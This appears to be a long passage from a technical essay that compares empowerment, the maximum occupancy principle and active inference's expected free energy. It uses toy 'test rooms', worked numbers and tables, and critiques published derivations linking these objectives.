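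The state entropy in this formula is the same term that empowerment subtracts. The table gives the value per step in the test rooms when α is 1 and the agent presses both buttons equally often, which is the best policy in each room. The table also includes a column for β = −1, which the original definition does not cover.

| Room | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
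| Switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Noisy switch | 1.469 bits | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Random | 3 bits | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0 bits |
| Dead | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The agent prefers the random room when β is 1 and has no preference when β is 0, the setting in most of the paper's experiments. With β at 0, the dead room is as good as the switch room because the agent can still choose which button to press, even though neither has any effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that β makes no difference in a deterministic world.

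They suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment, since the agent would then prefer varied actions with predictable results. With α = 1 and β = −1, the value per step is

H(A) − H(S′|A) = I(A;S′) + [H(A) − H(S′)]

where the present state is known and the term in brackets is the error. This is the same mixed expression that Kiefer used to write empowerment as a free energy, and it fails in the same two rooms. In the dead room, for example, it treats useless buttons as options. Kiefer also considers a negative β "a departure from the spirit" of maximum occupancy, whose aim is to seek variety and not to suppress it.

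Two of the paper's experiments show what a positive β does. In the first, an agent lived in four rooms, each with a food source. In one room, every action moved it to a random neighboring cell. The agent spent more time in that room when β was larger. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time there, because they couldn't rely on reaching food. In the second experiment, an agent controlled a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and almost always when β was 1. The agent gained entropy from the pet's movements, even though it couldn't steer them. The authors describe this behavior as a basic form of altruism.

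Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct small worlds in which only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. In one of these worlds, an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle with both weights set to 1 takes the revealing action only a third of the time. In another, an agent that maximizes the entropy of the states it visits goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. Empowerment doesn't guarantee exploration either. In a third world, an agent can learn whether an alarm will ever ring, but only by giving up a display that responds to its buttons. An agent that maximizes empowerment keeps the display, which it can already control.

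### Is death a low-entropy state?

Agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle avoid dying because the models represent death as an absorbing state. The agent can't leave this state and has only one action in it, so neither actions nor states vary and the value is zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this as a built-in survival instinct. Its strength follows from the optimal policy, which chooses action a with a probability proportional to

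exp{[β H(S′|s,a) + γ E V(s′)]/α}

with entropies in natural-logarithm units.

Suppose an agent with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 has three buttons, two that keep it alive and one that kills it. It presses the fatal button about once in 1,000 presses. If we remove one of the safe buttons, it presses the fatal one about once in six presses. With only one safe button, the agent can vary its actions only by sometimes pressing the fatal one, so staying alive is worth less to it.

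Kiefer objects to the assumption that death has zero entropy. When an animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, so physical entropy rises. An agent that only maximizes entropy should then favor death. It avoids death only if the model already separates the agent from its environment and defines value in terms of what that agent can do.

This assumption strongly affects the three-button agent. Suppose that after death four lamps light at random forever, as in the random room, and that β is 1. Death is now worth 2 bits per step, and the agent presses the fatal button 47 percent of the time. If β is 0, the lamps don't matter and the agent avoids the fatal button as often as before. But this works only because the modeler has decided that a dead agent has one action left, and Kiefer's point is that deciding this already assumes the boundary.

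There doesn't seem to be a direct reply. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, which shares an author with the original proposal, cites Kiefer's comparison of the two theories and agrees that maximum occupancy contains an implicit counterpart to a preference for survival. It attributes this to the absorbing states but doesn't explain why death should be one. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) offers a possible justification, though not as an answer to Kiefer. It argues that death is absorbing from the agent's perspective because the agent can no longer act or recover, even if someone else could repair parts of it. This is a reasonable definition of death for an agent, but it also presupposes the boundary.

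Empowerment also needs a boundary, because someone has to specify which variables are actions and which are sensor readings. Once they have, a dead agent, such as the one eaten by a predator, has zero empowerment. This requires no further assumption about how many actions are still available or how disordered the agent's remains are.

### Groups that choose between doors

In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Richard Mann and Roman Garnett use future entropy to explain why animals and people stay together. In their simplest example, a group faces two doors. One door, chosen at random, leads to four further options, and the other leads to only one. For each of the two possible arrangements, the model makes all five final options equally likely for every agent, so each agent takes the door with four options with probability 4/5. The model then averages over the two arrangements.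 In a group of eight, all members choose the same door 16.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if each had tossed a coin.

For a single agent in a known world, this example meets all the conditions for agreement, and path entropy and two-step empowerment are both log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the behavior differs. An empowerment maximizer would always take the door with 2 bits of empowerment behind it over the door with none. Mann and Garnett's agents take the door with none one time in five, because they sample their actions from the distribution that empowerment uses only to score a state.

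The general model replaces the five options with randomly branching trees of future choices. If no branch dies out and A agents have already chosen the first door and B agents the second, the next agent chooses the first with probability

(A + 1)/(A + B + 2)

After three agents have taken the first door and one has taken the second, this probability is 2/3. The rule resembles Weber's law, in which responses depend on the relative sizes of stimuli. Some studies of insects, fish and humans support it, but others have found that individuals follow the majority more sharply. Mann and Garnett suggest that many small Weber-type responses could add up to this sharper response. If branches can die out, the model predicts stronger agreement, which also helps one member's warning spread through the group.

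However, the argument that groups stay together to maximize their path entropy fails in the two-door example. If two agents can't tell which door is richer, independent coin tosses give them 4 bits of path entropy on average, while the model's more cohesive choices give 3.90. The averaged distribution is the best forecast for an observer who doesn't know which door is richer but watches agents who tend to choose it. This reading also explains the formula for the next agent, who can treat the earlier choices as evidence about what lies behind each door.

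## What does expected free energy ask an agent to do?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference as a single theory of perception and action. It builds on homeostasis, an organism's ability to keep quantities such as blood sugar within a healthy range. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes how the theory extends this idea to behavior in general. The agent's target is a probability distribution over observations, and it acts to bring its predicted observations close to this target.

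The agent compares policies by their expected free energy and favors those with lower scores. If it has no preferences and already knows how its world works, it most favors policies whose outcomes it can't predict but will see clearly. Maximizing empowerment favors outcomes the agent can determine, so the two objectives can lead to opposite choices.

### Free energy in perception

An active inference agent has a generative model, which gives the probability P(s) of each state of the world and the probability P(o|s) of each observation in that state. The agent may not see the state directly, so it has to infer it from what it observes. Bayes' rule gives the correct beliefs but often takes too much computation. The agent instead adjusts approximate beliefs Q(s) to minimize the variational free energy

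F = D(Q(s)‖P(s)) − E log₂ P(o|s)

The KL divergence, called the complexity, measures how far the beliefs have moved from the prior P(s). The average after it, called the accuracy, is high if the beliefs make the observation likely.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off. A sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time reads "on". If the agent ignores the reading, F is 1.74 bits. If it becomes certain that the lamp is on, F is 1.15 bits. F is lowest, at 1 bit, when the agent gives a 90 percent probability to the lamp being on, which Bayes' rule also gives. F cannot fall below the surprise of the observation, −log₂ P(o), which is 1 bit here because the sensor had a probability of ½ of reading "on".

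### From perception to policies

The agent has no observations from the future, so it has to average over the ones it predicts. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the expected free energy of a policy π for one future step as

G(π) = E[log₂ Q(s|π) − log₂ P̃(o,s)]

Here Q(s|π) is the distribution of states that the agent predicts under the policy, and P̃(o,s) is a biased version of its model in which preferred outcomes are likely. For a longer horizon, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. (Papers on active inference usually use natural logarithms, but bits make the comparison with empowerment easier.)

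The biased model combines the agent's preferences P̃(o) with its ordinary beliefs about which state lies behind an observation, so P̃(o,s) = P̃(o) Q(s|o,π). Substituting this gives

G(π) = −E log₂ P̃(o) − E log₂ [Q(s|o,π)/Q(s|π)]

The last average is the information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the state. Expected free energy therefore equals minus the sum of the expected log preference and the information gain.

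Information gain is also the mutual information between state and observation, H(O) − H(O|S), where both entropies are for the given policy. Replacing it in the formula and regrouping the terms gives

G(π) = [−E log₂ P̃(o) − H(O)] + H(O|S) = D(Q(o|π)‖P̃(o)) + H(O|S)

The other standard decomposition of expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

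*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the role of information gain with a three-armed gambling machine. One outer arm wins money and the other loses it, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing one. The middle arm pays nothing and reveals the winning arm. Every fixed sequence of pulls has the same expected payoff, so payoff alone gives the player no reason to start in the middle. But the middle arm provides 1 bit of information, while a pull of an outer arm provides only 0.531 bits if the good arm wins nine times in ten and the bad arm one time in ten.

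An agent that minimizes G would therefore pull the middle arm, but only because it values information in itself. It has not planned how to use that information. Friston and colleagues propose a recursive version in which the agent imagines each possible observation, how its beliefs would change, and what it would do next. This makes the planning closed-loop, whereas most applications of active inference score open-loop policies.

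### The test rooms

Suppose an agent knows how all four test rooms work, prefers each lamp equally and sees the lamps perfectly, so ambiguity is zero. A policy is to enter a room and press one of its buttons. The risk is 2 bits minus the entropy of the lamp given that press, which is 2 bits in the switch room, 1.53 in the noisy switch room, 0 in the random room and 2 in the dead room.

The agent chooses the random room. If it instead picks each policy with probability proportional to 2^(−G), a common rule in active inference, it goes there 54 percent of the time.

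The two decompositions explain this choice differently. In terms of risk, the random room is the only one where all four lamps are equally likely, which is the distribution the agent prefers. In terms of information gain, seeing which lamp lights there gives the agent 2 bits. But those bits are useless to the agent because the next lamp will be just as unpredictable.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) list another formulation of expected free energy: minus the entropy of the predicted states minus the expected log of the preferred model. They suggest that the entropy term favors policies that keep "our options open". The entropy is calculated for a policy that already fixes the agent's actions, so the remaining variety comes from chance. Empowerment subtracts that variety, so the two quantities differ despite the similar description.

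Many versions of expected free energy also subtract a novelty term, the information the agent expects to gain about unknown parameters of its model, such as which button lights which lamp. This term disappears once the agent has learned the wiring, but the random room still attracts the agent because each new lamp gives it new information about the state.

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) therefore keep novelty and drop the information gain about states. They also add a penalty for randomness in how the world changes, which they note standard expected free energy lacks. Once an agent has learned the test rooms, this penalty is proportional to 0.47 bits in the noisy switch room, 2 bits in the random room and zero in the other two. The agent now avoids the random room but has no preference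 between the switch room and the dead room, so the objective is still not empowerment.

### Noise in the world and noise in the senses

Suppose the agent can't see the lamps and has to read a display instead. The state is the lamp that lights, and the observation is the lamp the display shows. The table adds two such rooms to the original four. In both, the buttons work perfectly and only the display is faulty.

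| Room | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Noisy switch | 1.53 bits | 0 bits | 1.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Dead | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Switch, with a display that swaps lamps 1 and 2 one time in ten | 1.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 2 bits | 0.53 bits |
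| Switch, with a display that shows any of the four lamps at random | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Scrambling the display makes the observations as varied as in the random room, so risk falls to zero. But ambiguity rises by the same amount, and the score stays at 2 bits. The agent already knows which lamp its press will light, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

Expected free energy rewards noise in the world but not in the senses. Both kinds of noise lower empowerment, because they make the agent's final sensor reading less informative about what it pressed.

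In both the noisy switch room and the room with the slightly faulty display, an agent that presses the first button sees lamp 1 nine times in ten and lamp 2 otherwise. The predicted observations are identical, but the scores differ by 0.47 bits. Gottwald and Braun give a similar example and question why a rational agent with preferences over observations should consider anything except how likely each observation is. One answer is that a clear view of the world helps with later decisions, but an agent that plans recursively would already count this benefit through the better choices the information allows.

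### What preferences change

Stronger preferences can keep the agent out of the random room, but they don't necessarily make it seek control. Suppose the agent gives lamp 1 a preferred probability of 0.7 and each other lamp 0.1. If it sees the lamps perfectly, the best press in the switch room scores 0.51 bits, because lamp 1 always lights. The dead room scores the same, and the random room now scores 0.62 bits. The noisy switch room has the best (lowest) score, 0.33 bits.

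The agent prefers the unreliable button because risk measures how closely the predicted distribution matches the preferred one. Lighting lamp 1 nine times in ten is closer to the target of seven in ten than lighting it every time. An agent that maximized only the expected log preference would avoid the unreliable button and always light lamp 1. Gottwald and Braun identify this as a basic difference between the theories, since an agent can try either to reproduce a preferred distribution or to reach outcomes with a high preferred probability.

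### Preferences over states or over outcomes

An agent may also have preferences about the state itself, such as its actual blood sugar, and not about what it observes. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives formulas for both cases. If the biased model is P̃(o,s) = P(o|s) P̃(s), the score becomes

G(π) = D(Q(s|π)‖P̃(s)) + H(O|S)

The ambiguity is the same as before, but the risk now compares predicted states with preferred states. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) presents both versions and notes that the version based on outcomes assumes the agent's approximate beliefs are close to the exact ones. Even with exact beliefs, the two versions can rank policies differently. The table compares them for equal preferences over lamps and equal preferences over what the agent sees.

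| Room | Preferences over observations | Preferences over lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy switch, seen perfectly | 1.53 bits | 1.53 bits |
| Switch, with a display that shows any lamp at random | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Random, with a display stuck on lamp 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

An agent with preferences over observations would choose the noisy switch room. If its preferences were over the lamps instead, it would choose the random room with the stuck display, where the lamps vary exactly as it prefers, even though it never sees them vary.

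Champion and colleagues trace part of the problem to notation. Many papers use P(o) both for the observations an agent prefers and for the observations its model predicts, and the two generally differ. Preferences over observations also can't be chosen freely if they have to agree with preferences over states. For instance, if a display is wrong one time in ten, no distribution over lamps 1 and 2 would make the agent see lamp 1 more than 90 percent of the time, so a preference for seeing it 99 percent of the time matches no preference over the lamps.

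Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition of expected free energy from which all four common formulations follow. The one they found works only for a limited class of preferences over observations, and nobody has yet given an independent reason for adopting it. Another definition has a justification but yields only two of the formulations: risk over states plus ambiguity, and the version with the entropy of predicted states.

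### Where does the objective come from?

Friston and colleagues, who are proponents of active inference, state that expected free energy can be motivated from first principles. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls it a fairly universal objective for selecting the paths that autonomous systems take. According to Millidge and colleagues, the usual argument is that an agent that minimizes free energy must also expect to choose policies that minimize it in the future, since otherwise it would not be an agent that minimizes free energy.

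Millidge and colleagues object that this argument does not lead to the formula for G. If one takes the variational free energy and averages it over future observations, the result is what they call the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[log₂ Q(s|o,π) − log₂ P̃(o,s)]

The free energy of the future differs from G only in using the agent's beliefs after the observation, where G uses its beliefs before it. As a result, G equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. The drive to seek information is therefore part of the definition of G and does not follow from minimizing free energy.

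They also conclude that an agent minimizing the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. That conclusion is too strong for the biased model they use to derive expected free energy. With that model, the free energy of the future reduces to −E log₂ P̃(o), so the agent is indifferent to information rather than averse to it. In the test rooms with equal preferences, this free energy is 2 bits everywhere.

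Their argument about bounds is more convincing. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on −E log₂ P̃(o), the expected surprise measured against the agent's preferences, so an agent that lowers it limits how large that surprise can be. Expected free energy is a lower bound if the agent's beliefs are exact, so lowering it does not limit the surprise. In the random room, G is 0 bits but the expected surprise is 2 bits.

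Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative objective, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, taken over states and observations together. This objective has a clear meaning and still contains the information gain. But with the same biased model, the ambiguity cancels out and the objective equals risk over observations alone. The room with the scrambled display then scores 0 bits, as good as the random room, so the new objective rewards noise in the senses as well as noise in the world.

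In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) take the opposite approach and derive the standard objective from variational free energy. They add factors to the generative model that represent preferences over states, and others, called epistemic priors, that make some plans, states and observations more probable in advance. They prove that the variational free energy of this extended model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity term and a constant.

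The proof shows that expected free energy can be written as a variational free energy, but the epistemic priors already make information-seeking plans more probable. One of these priors gives each plan a weight that grows exponentially with the entropy of the states it leads to. In the test rooms, this makes a plan that ends in the random room four times as probable as one that ends in the switch room, before the preferences have any effect. An agent with different priors would have a different objective, so the proof doesn't explain why an agent should minimize expected free energy.

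The epistemic priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is adjusting, which Gottwald and Braun had already objected to in older versions of active inference. In ordinary variational inference, the agent fits its beliefs to a fixed reference. If the reference changes along with the beliefs, it is no longer clear what the minimum represents. The newer work has a practical benefit regardless of this dispute. Nuijten and colleagues can plan with general inference methods instead of a specialized search through policies, and they solved a grid puzzle with a locked door that is too large for earlier table-based methods.

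### Two meanings of free energy

Gottwald and Braun distinguish two quantities that researchers call free energy. One, which they call free energy from constraints, balances the average of some quantity against entropy. Suppose all we know about a die is that its average throw is 2. Of all the distributions with this average, the one with the greatest entropy gives a throw of 1 a probability of about 48 percent, and makes each higher number about 53 percent as likely as the number before it. The required average determines the relative weight of the average and the entropy. In models of decision-making, the same trade-off describes an agent that weighs the value of a good choice against the effort of thinking about it.

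Variational free energy, by contrast, measures error. In the example of the lamp and the sensor, it showed how far each belief was from the one that Bayes' rule gives. There is a trade-off between complexity and accuracy, but it doesn't require choosing a weight, because their sum is just a way to calculate this error. One can convert either formula into the other, but Gottwald and Braun stress that they still have different purposes.

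Expected free energy, G, differs from both variational and thermodynamic free energy. The agent fits its beliefs by minimizing variational free energy, not G, and no external constraint determines the weights of risk and ambiguity in G. The shared name therefore doesn't justify applying results from thermodynamics or variational inference to G without separate proof.

### Replacing the objective

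In 2018, Biehl and colleagues separated active inference into inferring what each sequence of actions would lead to, scoring those predictions, and turning the scores into actions. Expected free energy is used only for the scoring, and any other function that assigns a number to the agent's predictions for a sequence of actions can replace it. They show how to do this with empowerment, predictive information and the information gained about the model's parameters.

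The table gives the probability that the agent chooses each test room under each objective. The agent's knowledge and its rule for choosing stay the same, and higher empowerment or predictive information counts as better. For expected free energy, the agent prefers all lamps equally.

| Room | Expected free energy | One-step empowerment | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 14% | 37% | 25% |
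| Noisy switch | 19% | 27% | 25% |
| Random | 54% | 18% | 25% |
| Dead | 14% | 18% | 25% |

Predictive information gives the agent no reason to prefer any room, because every plan scores zero once the agent knows the wiring.

Biehl and colleagues treat preferences as external and say they could be added to any of these objectives, so they mostly leave out the risk term. Leaving it out is different from giving every observation an equal preference. Without risk, expected free energy is ambiguity minus novelty. Both are zero in all four rooms for an agent that knows the wiring and sees the lamps, so the agent no longer favors the random room.

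They also asked whether active inference is ordinary variational inference applied to some generative model, but they could neither find such a model in the literature nor construct one. The 2015 version they studied needs an extra step in which the agent's adjustable beliefs also determine the prior probability of its actions. With that step, the function the agent minimizes is, strictly speaking, no longer a variational free energy.

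The objectives are interchangeable, which is evidence against the view that active inference requires expected free energy. It is not evidence that the objectives are equivalent or, as some researchers hold, that empowerment is a special case of active inference. The same planning method can use all of them because it requires so little of the score. Empowerment also takes more computation, because scoring a plan by it requires a further maximization over the actions that could follow the plan.

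## Is empowerment a special case of active inference?

In an appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues write a free energy as risk minus empowerment. They conclude that empowerment is a special case of active inference, the case "when all policies are equally risky". The formula is correct, but the risk term already contains the quantity they call empowerment, so that quantity cancels out. A theorem about channel capacity does link risk and empowerment exactly, but it does not make one theory a special case of the other.

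### From expected free energy to risk minus empowerment

The expected free energy G from the previous section scores one policy at a time. A fixed policy carries no information about anything, so no part of G can be empowerment. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) relates active inference to six other frameworks by showing which of G's terms each one keeps. The six include Bayesian decision theory and reinforcement learning, but not empowerment.

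Friston and colleagues instead use a generalized free energy, which scores a whole distribution Q(π) over policies. The version they use for empowerment is

F = E[log₂ Q(s,π) − log₂ P̃(s) − β log₂ P(o|s)]

Here P̃(s) is the distribution of states that the agent prefers, P(o|s) describes how clearly it sees the state, and β is a weight. Write Π for the agent's choice of policy, S for the final state and O for the final observation. The formula then splits into three parts:

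F = average risk − H(Π) + β H(O|S)

The average risk is the divergence of predicted from preferred states, averaged over policies. H(Π) is the entropy of the agent's choice of policy, and H(O|S) is the ambiguity. If β is 1, F is the average expected free energy minus H(Π).

For the link to empowerment, Friston and colleagues set

β = H(Π|S) / H(O|S)

The numerator is the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed that remains for someone who sees only where it ended up. They associate a positive β with systems such as mice and people, who can reach the same place by many routes. With this weight, the last two parts of F become −H(Π) + H(Π|S), which is minus the mutual information between policy and state:

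F = average risk − I(Π;S)

Friston and colleagues call I(Π;S) empowerment. (Their next formula, which splits it into policy entropy and ambiguity, gives the ambiguity the wrong sign.) But I(Π;S) measures how the mixture of policies the agent actually uses affects the state of the world, whereas standard empowerment uses the best mixture and measures its effect on what the agent senses. In the switch room with a display that shows a random lamp, I(Π;S) is 1 bit when the agent presses both buttons equally often. The agent never learns which lamp lit, so its standard empowerment is zero.

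### A weight that changes with the policy

The weight β can't stay fixed while the agent looks for the best behavior, because H(Π|S) depends on the distribution Q(π) that the agent is choosing. The weights in an objective are normally fixed during this search.

In the room with a hundred buttons, ninety-nine light lamp 1 and one lights lamp 2. Suppose the display swaps the two lamps one time in ten and the agent prefers all four lamps equally. Every button then has a risk of 2 bits, so the condition of equal risk holds. β is 14.0 if the agent uses all the buttons equally often and 7.1 if it presses the lamp 2 button half the time.

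If we recalculate β for each mixture, F falls from 1.92 bits for equal presses to 1 bit when the odd button gets half the presses. The agent that minimizes F therefore finds the mixture that transmits the most information about the lamp, as the claim requires. But if β is fixed at any value, including the usual 1, every button has the same risk and the same ambiguity, so only the policy entropy H(Π) is left to optimize. The agent then presses all hundred buttons equally often and transmits 0.08 bits.

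Equal risk is therefore not enough to turn ordinary active inference into empowerment maximization. The weight β must also vary with the agent's behavior in exactly the right way, and it has no finite value when the agent sees the state perfectly but the state doesn't reveal the policy, because the ambiguity in the denominator is then zero. The formula "average risk minus I(Π;S)" doesn't contain β, so we can use it to test the claim in the original rooms.

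### Why the empowerment cancels

The average squared distance of a set of darts from the bullseye has two parts: the spread of the darts around their own center, and the squared distance from that center to the bullseye. KL divergence splits in the same way. The average risk of the agent's policies is

average risk = I(Π;S) + D(Q(s)‖P̃(s))

where Q(s) is the distribution over states with all the agent's policies mixed together. The mutual information measures how far the policies spread around their common average, and the last term measures how far this average lies from the agent's preferences. Substituting this into the free energy leaves

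F = D(Q(s)‖P̃(s))

Friston and colleagues subtract the spread from a quantity that already includes it. They do not take this last step in their appendix, but the step needs no assumptions beyond theirs.

We can check it in the test rooms. The agent sees the lamps perfectly, prefers all four equally and presses both buttons equally often.

| Room | Average risk | Information about the lamp in the press | Free energy | Entropy of the lamp |
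|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Noisy switch | 1.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The two switch rooms have the same expected free energy, although one has nearly twice the empowerment of the other. Noise lowers both the information in the press and the risk by 0.469 bits. The random room, where the agent has no influence, has the best (lowest) expected free energy. With equal preferences, expected free energy equals 2 bits minus the entropy of the lamp, so an agent that minimizes it maximizes future entropy.

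Other preferences don't necessarily break the tie. Suppose the agent gives lamp 1 a preferred probability of 0.7 and each other lamp 0.1. In either switch room, the best it can do is light lamp 1 seven times in eight, which gives a free energy of 0.32 bits. The noisy buttons don't raise the free energy as long as the agent can still produce the mixture of lamps it wants.

Friston and colleagues come close to this result in the appendix. They are interested in systems that reach a steady state, in which the distribution over final states equals the preferred one. They note in the caption of their closing diagram that risk then becomes the mutual information between policies and states. The free energy at a steady state is therefore zero, whether the agent has a lot of influence or none.

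### What equal risk rescues

Part of the claim is true. If every policy in a given situation has the same risk r, then F = r − I(Π;S), and an agent that minimizes F maximizes the information that its choice of policy transmits, as happened in the room with a hundred buttons. Ji and colleagues call this maximizing effective empowerment. If the agent also sees the final state perfectly, it reaches the full channel capacity.

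If the agent is to choose between situations, the condition must be stricter, with risk equal across rooms as well as within each one. All four test rooms have equal risk within them, but that isn't enough to ensure that the free energy favors the room with more empowerment. The switch room and the dead room both have a risk of 2 bits, and between these two the free energy favors the one with more empowerment.

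No preferences over the lamps can make all the buttons in the switch room and the noisy switch room equally risky. The two buttons in the switch room are equally risky only if the agent prefers lamps 1 and 2 equally. The noisy buttons then have 0.469 bits less risk than the reliable ones, because noise that spreads outcomes over equally preferred states lowers risk. More generally, if an agent prefers all states equally, policies are equally risky only when they leave the same uncertainty about the outcome. Under this condition, as before, maximizing future entropy ranks states in the same order as empowerment. The special case therefore covers worlds in which all options are equally noisy, and leaves out the differences in noise that empowerment and entropy treat differently.

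### A lemma with the opposite sign

The same appendix begins with a different argument for minimizing free energy. In their first lemma, Friston and colleagues prove that the generalized free energy with β = 1 is an upper bound on D(Q(o)‖P̃(o)), the divergence between what the agent will observe overall and what it prefers to observe. They break the free energy down into this divergence plus several nonnegative terms, including I(Π;O), the mutual information between policies and observations.

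Here the agent is penalized for its influence. In the switch room with equal preferences, the average risk of 2 bits consists of 1 bit of divergence and 1 bit of influence. Friston and colleagues write that when the agent minimizes the limit, policies and outcomes become independent. If they are fully independent, the agent's choice makes no difference to what it observes, as in the random and dead rooms.

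They welcome this independence because they are looking for systems that settle into the same distribution from any starting state. For example, a warm-blooded animal's temperature should end up near the same value whether the animal runs or rests. But a theory can't treat the same mutual information as a cost in one result and a goal in another without specifying which applies. The adjustable β removes the conflict only by exactly offsetting the mutual information cost, which leaves the agent no reason to seek or avoid influence.

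### The same pattern in a broader framework

*Sophisticated Inference* shares three of its five authors with *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), a larger attempt at unification. Hafner and colleagues describe an agent by the joint distribution of its inputs and its internal variables, such as beliefs, skills or actions. The agent tries to bring this distribution close to a target distribution, which serves as both its model of the world and its preferences. They present this framework as a way to categorize objectives and include no experiments.

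If the internal variable is the action, the divergence from the target equals a preference term minus a term for information about the action. Hafner and colleagues classify the objective as empowerment when the target is expressive, meaning that it represents how inputs and actions depend on each other. If the target is factorized, inputs and actions are independent under it, which leaves only the entropy of the actions.

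This distinction closely matches the two ways of treating β. A factorized target acts like a fixed β, under which the agent varies its presses whether or not they have an effect. An expressive target that correctly infers the action from the input acts like the adjustable β, and the information cancels again. This follows from an identity in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), which splits the joint divergence into the divergence between actual and preferred inputs, plus a penalty for mismatch between the actual and target beliefs about the hidden variable. When the target's inference about the action is exact, the penalty is zero and only the divergence between actual and preferred inputs remains.

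A designer can avoid the cancellation by fixing the target's inference in advance. Suppose the target assigns probability 0.99 to the first button given lamp 1, and the same probability to the second button given lamp 2. If both lamps are equally preferred and the agent presses each button equally often, the divergence is 1.01 bits in the switch room and 1.21 bits in the noisy one, so the agent prefers reliable buttons. But this preference for control comes from the requirement, which the designer built into the target, that lamps identify buttons, and not from the general principle of minimizing divergence.

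### Kiefer's derivation

Kiefer quotes the claim about equal risk and supports it with a separate argument that starts from empowerment. The first step equates the mutual information between policy π and final observation o with H(π) − H(o|π), the mixed expression that fails in the random and dead rooms. This step appears in both the February 2025 preprint and the revised version that *Entropy* published on March 31. Earlier in both versions, Kiefer lists the correct identities, H(X) − H(X|Y) and H(Y) − H(Y|X). The faulty line continues with a correct expression for mutual information as a KL divergence, so its two halves are inconsistent.

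To obtain something that looks like a free energy, Kiefer reverses the sign and replaces H(o|π) with the ambiguity plus the entropy of the final state under the policy. This replacement is valid only if the observation reveals the state to someone who knows the policy. In the random room with a display stuck on lamp 1, H(o|π) is zero, but the replacement gives 2 bits. Kiefer then treats the remaining entropies as the information between policy and state, which repeats the mix-up of the first step, and arrives at

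free energy of empowerment = ambiguity − I(π;s)

This last line is correct in all four original test rooms, where the first line was not. The agent sees the lamps perfectly in those rooms, so the ambiguity is zero and the information about the lamp is also the information about the observation. The formula fails when the display is bad enough. The table compares the influence implied by the formula, I(π;s) minus the ambiguity, with the actual one-step empowerment in the switch room.

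| Display in the switch room | Influence implied by Kiefer's formula | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the lamp correctly | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swaps lamps 1 and 2 one time in ten | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Shows any of the four lamps at random | −1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always shows lamp 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A stuck display has zero ambiguity in the technical sense, because the agent can predict it perfectly. The ambiguity term therefore doesn't penalize the display for being useless.

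The correct version of Kiefer's formula subtracts I(Π;S|O), the information about the policy that the state contains and the observation misses:

I(Π;O) = I(Π;S) − I(Π;S|O)

Part of Kiefer's interpretation is therefore correct. To have empowerment, an agent needs influence over the state and a sensor that detects its effects. Kiefer is also right that empowerment combines variety with control, since this follows from the identities that Kiefer states correctly.

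Kiefer's more direct argument is that expected free energy without preferences reduces to information gain, so that an agent minimizing it maximizes the mutual information between states and observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes the same reduction and relates it to intrinsic motivation in general. Kiefer goes further and infers that the agent effectively maximizes the information between actions and observations, as an empowered agent would. The chain rule shows that these are two separate parts of one total, provided that policies affect observations only through the state:

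I(S;O) = I(Π;O) + I(S;O|Π)

The total is the information the observation provides about the state. The first part is the information that the agent's choice of policy already accounts for, and the second is the information gain, averaged over policies. An agent that presses both buttons equally often has the following values in the test rooms.

| Room | Total | Influence of the press | Information gain |
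|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Noisy switch | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Removing the preferences from expected free energy thus leaves the total minus influence. When the total is fixed, as in the two switch rooms, an agent can gain more information only by having less influence.

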